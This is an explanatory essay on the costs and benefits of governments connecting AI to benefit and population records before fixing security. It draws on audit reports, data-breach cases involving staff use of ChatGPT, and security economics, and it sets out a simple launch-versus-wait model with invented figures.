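Every year a specialist team at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions checks a sample of benefit claims. According to the department's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), it overpaid £9.9 billion in the year to March 2026, or 3.2 percent of its benefit spending. Fraud accounted for about £6.8 billion, and mistakes by claimants and officials made up the rest. After recoveries, the loss was £8.6 billion.

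American federal agencies estimated that they made about $186 billion in improper payments in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Payment Integrity* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. About $153 billion of that was overpayments. The total includes honest mistakes, so it doesn't measure fraud, and it leaves out some large programmes.

AI could recover only part of such sums. The Government Digital Service, which sets Britain's digital strategy, believes that data analytics, including AI, could save up to £6 billion a year across government. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) explains that officials reached this figure by applying the savings from one project in the benefits department to the whole public sector, ignoring the cost of achieving them. Some bodies do report good returns, such as £15 for each £1 spent at Network Rail, which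 runs the railway tracks. But the auditors found that savings so far were modest. In March 2026 the Public Accounts Committee doubted that all public bodies were set up to achieve the £6 billion, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*.

The causes of fraud also limit what linked records can reveal. The largest cause in Universal Credit is undeclared earnings, mostly from self-employment. If a plumber takes cash and doesn't declare it, no other agency will have a record of it. Disability benefits have a similar problem, because most overpayments arise when a claimant's condition improves and nobody reports it. Linking records should work better against people who hide savings or a partner. The department also expects a targeted review of claims to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, according to the National Audit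 Office, so only savings beyond that can be credited to an AI project.

The department also underpaid claimants by £1.2 billion in the same year, partly because some pensioners' records lack the years they spent caring for children or relatives. A system that matched old records could find more of these people. Some of them will die before anyone corrects their pension, so waiting can do irreversible harm too.

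The evidence on slow services is thinner. Microsoft says the government's trial of its Copilot assistant, with more than 20,000 civil servants, saved 26 minutes per person per day, or over two hours a week. In the government's own staff survey, reported in *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026), only a quarter of civil servants said AI saved them an hour or more a week. Neither figure shows whether citizens waited less. Much of the saving probably came from drafting and summarising, which an assistant can do without access to a national register.

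### Staff who don't wait

Many public servants use AI whether or not their employer provides it. KPMG (2025) found that fewer than a quarter of Canadian public organisations had adopted AI, and that half of the public servants who used it at work relied on public tools. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Among enthusiastic AI users in workplaces that provided few tools or little support, 64 percent used personal logins and 70 percent used AI without their manager knowing. Google, which sells AI tools, sponsored the survey. Workplaces that provide good tools may also differ in other ways, so the figures don't prove that providing them would end this kind of use.

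Putting government data into AI tools can expose personal information. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at an Australian state agency uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. It held information on 2,031 people in a housing programme for a flood-prone region, including addresses, dates of birth and health details, according to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The authority has found no evidence that any outsider obtained the data.

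In the neighbouring state of Victoria, the privacy regulator investigated a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to draft a report on a case (OVIC, *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, 2024). Nearly 900 employees, almost 13 percent of the department's workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, according to the findings reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The department could not easily tell which of them had uploaded files and which had only opened the site.

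These cases are a good argument for giving staff an approved assistant and clear rules on what they may type into it, but a weaker one for connecting AI to the registers. A ministry could apply the strict order to its databases and still give staff a chat assistant for less sensitive work, as Singapore did with Pair. Some staff would be tempted to paste in sensitive files that the approved tool doesn't accept. The Australian agency dealt with that by limiting downloads and blocking uploads of personal information to AI tools.

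### Does a launch speed up the repairs or slow them down?

An AI project may be the only way for a ministry to get money for new software, modern logins and well-organised data. If so, launching early would bring those improvements forward. But the National Audit Office described fraud analytics as appealing because, in theory, with good linked data, it can pay off quickly without the wider reform that a full digital transformation needs. A minister who can get the savings without replacing the old system has less reason to replace it.

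The launch of HealthCare.gov, the American website for buying health insurance, is a well-documented case of repairs left until later, though it involved no AI. The site received a temporary security certificate on 27 September 2013, four days before it opened, with its security tests incomplete. A memo obtained by the Associated Press set out a six-month programme to reduce the risks (*HealthCare.gov security issues surface*, 2013). The responsible agency's chief information security officer, Teresa Fryer, had recommended refusing approval, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HealthCare.gov Launch* (2014).

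PBS reported that some testing was still incomplete in June 2014, more than eight months after the launch, and that investigators listed over 20 security issues to resolve. Congressional auditors at GAO found the agency had fixed some but not all of the original weaknesses. That summer a hacker got into one of the site's test servers, though officials said no personal data was taken. More than five million people had chosen a health plan through the site in its first enrolment season. The repairs ran late, but the officials who launched anyway could cite a large benefit and no known mass theft of data.

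*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) uses an economic model to explain why software companies often release faulty products early and repair them afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so a company has an incentive to release early and patch once the market has grown. A government also has to consider that a patch can fix the software but can't bring back stolen records.

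In their 2006 review *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore argue that security fails at least as often because of bad incentives as because of bad design, particularly when the people guarding a system don't suffer if it fails. For example, American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a cash machine withdrawal unless the bank could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, because their staff grew careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously.

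A ministry that connects AI to its records is often in the British banks' position. It gets the savings and the credit for the launch, while citizens bear most of the harm if the records are stolen. Anderson and Moore quote an attitude among software makers, "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and call it perfectly rational behaviour in many markets. Ministers have a similar incentive, because voters can see a new service but not a completed repair.

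### A small model of the choice

Suppose a ministry wants to connect AI to a register that will take T years to repair. Let B be the yearly benefit of the AI and L the loss from a bulk breach. The connection adds d1 to the yearly chance of such a breach before the repair, and d2 after it.

If the ministry launches now, it gains B each year and runs an expected loss of d1 × L each year until engineers finish the repair. If it waits, it gains nothing and adds no risk. After the repair, both choices give the same result. Launching now therefore beats waiting by:

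(B − d1 × L) × T

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose B is 150 million a year, L is 2,000 million (a loss of 100 for each of 20 million people), d1 is 6 percent, d2 is 2 percent and T is two years. The expected loss before the repair is 120 million a year, so launching now gains 30 million a year, or 60 million over the two years.

Now suppose that the launch distracts the ministry and the repair takes T2 years instead of T. In the additional years, the system runs at the higher risk when it could have been running at the lower one. This reduces the gain by:

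(d1 − d2) × L × (T2 − T)

If the repair takes five years instead of two, the gain from launching now falls by 4 percent of 2,000 million for each of the three extra years, or 240 million in total. Launching now then loses 180 million compared with waiting. Each year of delay in the repair costs 80 million, so a nine-month delay cancels the original gain of 60 million.

| What happens to the repair (invented figures) | Launching now compared with waiting |
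|---|---|
| It takes two years either way | Gains 60 million |
| It takes two years if the ministry waits, five if it launches | Loses 180 million |
| It takes five years either way | Gains 150 million |
| It takes two years if the ministry waits, one if it launches | Gains 140 million |

Waiting is justified only if launching first causes enough of the delay in repairs. If the repairs would have taken five years anyway, a ministry that waits for them gives up five years of benefits. Britain's abandoned 2030 security target shows that government repairs run late, but nobody has shown that AI projects caused the delay. Similarly, nobody knows how fast the HealthCare.gov tests would have gone if the site had stayed closed.

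The model also helps explain why pressure to finish the repair fades after a launch. At the end of the second year, with the repair unfinished, the connected system still gains 30 million a year after expected losses. Disconnecting it would lose that gain and annoy its users, so an auditor's threat to switch it off is hard to believe, and the engineers' managers know this.

### Who counts the loss

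Anderson and Moore's point about incentives can reverse the answer. If the ministry counts only a tenth of the harm, because citizens bear the rest, L falls to 200 million in its calculation. Launching now then seems to gain 276 million. If the repair slips to five years, launching still seems to gain 252 million, so the ministry is right to launch from its own point of view, although the country as a whole loses 180 million.

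A law that let citizens claim compensation without proving financial loss would make the ministry take more of the harm into account. After the breach at the American personnel office, a court approved a $63 million settlement in 2022, but only for people who could show that they had lost money. That is less than $3 for each person affected.

### How much security to buy

In the model, the repair is a fixed job, but a government also has to decide how much to spend on it. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) consider a company that can reduce the chance of a successful attack by spending more, with each additional dollar helping less than the one before. The company should stop when the next dollar would cut its expected loss by less than a dollar. For two broad classes of assumptions about how well spending works, they found that the best amount never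 exceeds 37 percent of the expected loss and is usually much lower. In the invented figures, the unrepaired connection adds 120 million a year in expected losses, so the ceiling would be about 44 million a year.

This ceiling is a poor guide for a population register. Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend their model to cover national or public assets, or potentially catastrophic losses. The model also treats every decision as made at a single moment, so it can't show whether to repair before or after a launch. Later work relaxed one of its assumptions and found cases where spending up to 100 percent of the expected loss was justified.

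One of their findings is still useful to a government. Extremely vulnerable information can be so expensive to protect that a company is better off spending its money on moderately vulnerable information. A ministry with a very old benefits database can also keep AI away from that database and connect the ones it can afford to secure.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Estonia could suspend the certificates on its flawed identity cards because owners could update them. Stolen fingerprints, like those taken from the American personnel office, cannot be replaced. They could become more useful to thieves if governments replace passwords with biometric logins, as Ellison wants, but the model counts such a theft as a one-off loss of fixed size. It also treats a 6 percent chance of losing 2,000 million as equivalent to a certain loss of 120 million, though few finance ministers would see them as equivalent.

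Economists first studied irreversible choices in decisions about land, such as whether to build a dam in a wild valley. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn more makes postponing such a project more attractive. A government that waits can use what it learns to decide whether to build, which it can't do once the dam is built. The value of keeping that choice open is called quasi-option value.

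Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set this out with two periods. Building brings a known benefit in the first period and turns out either well or badly in the second. If the government will know which by the second period, it should wait when the first period's benefit is smaller than the probability of a bad outcome times the harm it would do. In the invented example, waiting two years gives up 300 million in benefits. With a 20 percent chance that the connection would prove unsafe, waiting would be right only if the harm exceeded 1,500 million, leaving aside any theft in the first two years.

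Irreversibility doesn't automatically justify waiting. Arrow and Fisher wrote that it reduces the benefits of a project, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". Their argument for waiting also fits some AI projects better than others. Training a model on medical records or collecting a nation's fingerprints in one store is, like building a dam, much harder to undo than connecting a query tool.

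For a delay to be worth its cost, the government also has to learn something from it. The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of information gained by delaying. A ministry that postpones its launch for two years without testing or repairing anything gives up the benefits and learns almost nothing.

### What the staged order changes

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives without building from information that comes only from building. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. The need to drill strengthens the case for some development, but a few wells may be enough.

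Before connecting AI to records, engineers can check permissions and attack a test copy. Those tests won't show whether officers will read the requests they approve, or what strange documents claimants will upload. Engineers can learn both from a small launch.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant may open only the file of the claimant whose case an officer is handling. This limited launch provides 60 million of the yearly benefit and limits the loss from a theft to 200 million. The expected loss before the repair is 12 million a year, so the net gain is 48 million a year. Over two years that is 96 million, compared with 60 million for the full launch. If the launch delays the repair to five years, and full access has to wait for it, the ministry ends up 90 million worse off than if it had waited, which is half the loss from the full launch.

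Launching in stages also keeps some pressure on the ministry to finish the repairs, because delay after a limited launch costs 90 million a year in uncollected benefits, which the finance ministry will notice. After a full launch, a late repair would instead raise the chance of theft, which nobody would see until a theft happened.

This argument depends on finding a first step that brings much of the benefit with little of the risk. If a tenth of the risk brought only a tenth of the benefit, the limited launch would gain 3 million a year. Casework suits the staged order because officers need one file at a time. Fraud detection suits it less well because it needs many files at once, and the largest official savings estimates are for fraud.

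### Can anyone estimate the figures?

Officials can estimate B best. A benefits office could have the AI select some claims for review, pick others at random and compare how much money it recovers from each group. It would then have to subtract the cost of staff to check the flagged claims. British public bodies often haven't measured this, and the National Audit Office found that they could not always fully quantify their savings.

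L is harder to estimate. A government can add up the cost of letters, helplines and compensation, but it can't calculate the harm to a woman whose violent former husband learns her address. Officials could at least publish low and high estimates of L and show whether the decision changes between them.

The extra chance of a breach, d1, is the least certain figure and affects the result most. In the invented example, assuming no slippage, launching now is worthwhile only if d1 is below 7.5 percent. At 8 percent, launching now loses 20 million. If 50 agencies each ran a connected system for a year and none lost data, a true yearly chance of about 6 percent would still be plausible. Ruling out anything above 2 percent would take about 150 agency-years without a theft, and every theft would have to be noticed. No government has a record that long. Anderson and Moore argued in 2006 that nobody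 can manage these risks better until they can measure them better.

As attackers get better tools, d1 probably rises faster than d2, so the last years before a late repair are the most dangerous. A repaired system doesn't stay at d2, because its security approval goes out of date.

Governments could estimate the length of the repair, T, much better than they do. Every large ministry has a history of security projects with planned and actual completion dates. If those projects usually finished a year late, a ministry that promises two years should plan for three. An auditor could also compare projects that launched a new service before the security work with those that did not. That comparison would provide the evidence on slippage that the Britain and HealthCare.gov cases lack.

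Even when figures are uncertain, officials can work out which values would change their decision. An official who accepts a risk on the public's behalf, as Social Security's chief information officer did in July 2025, could be required to publish the chance of a breach and the delay in repairs at which they would no longer accept it.
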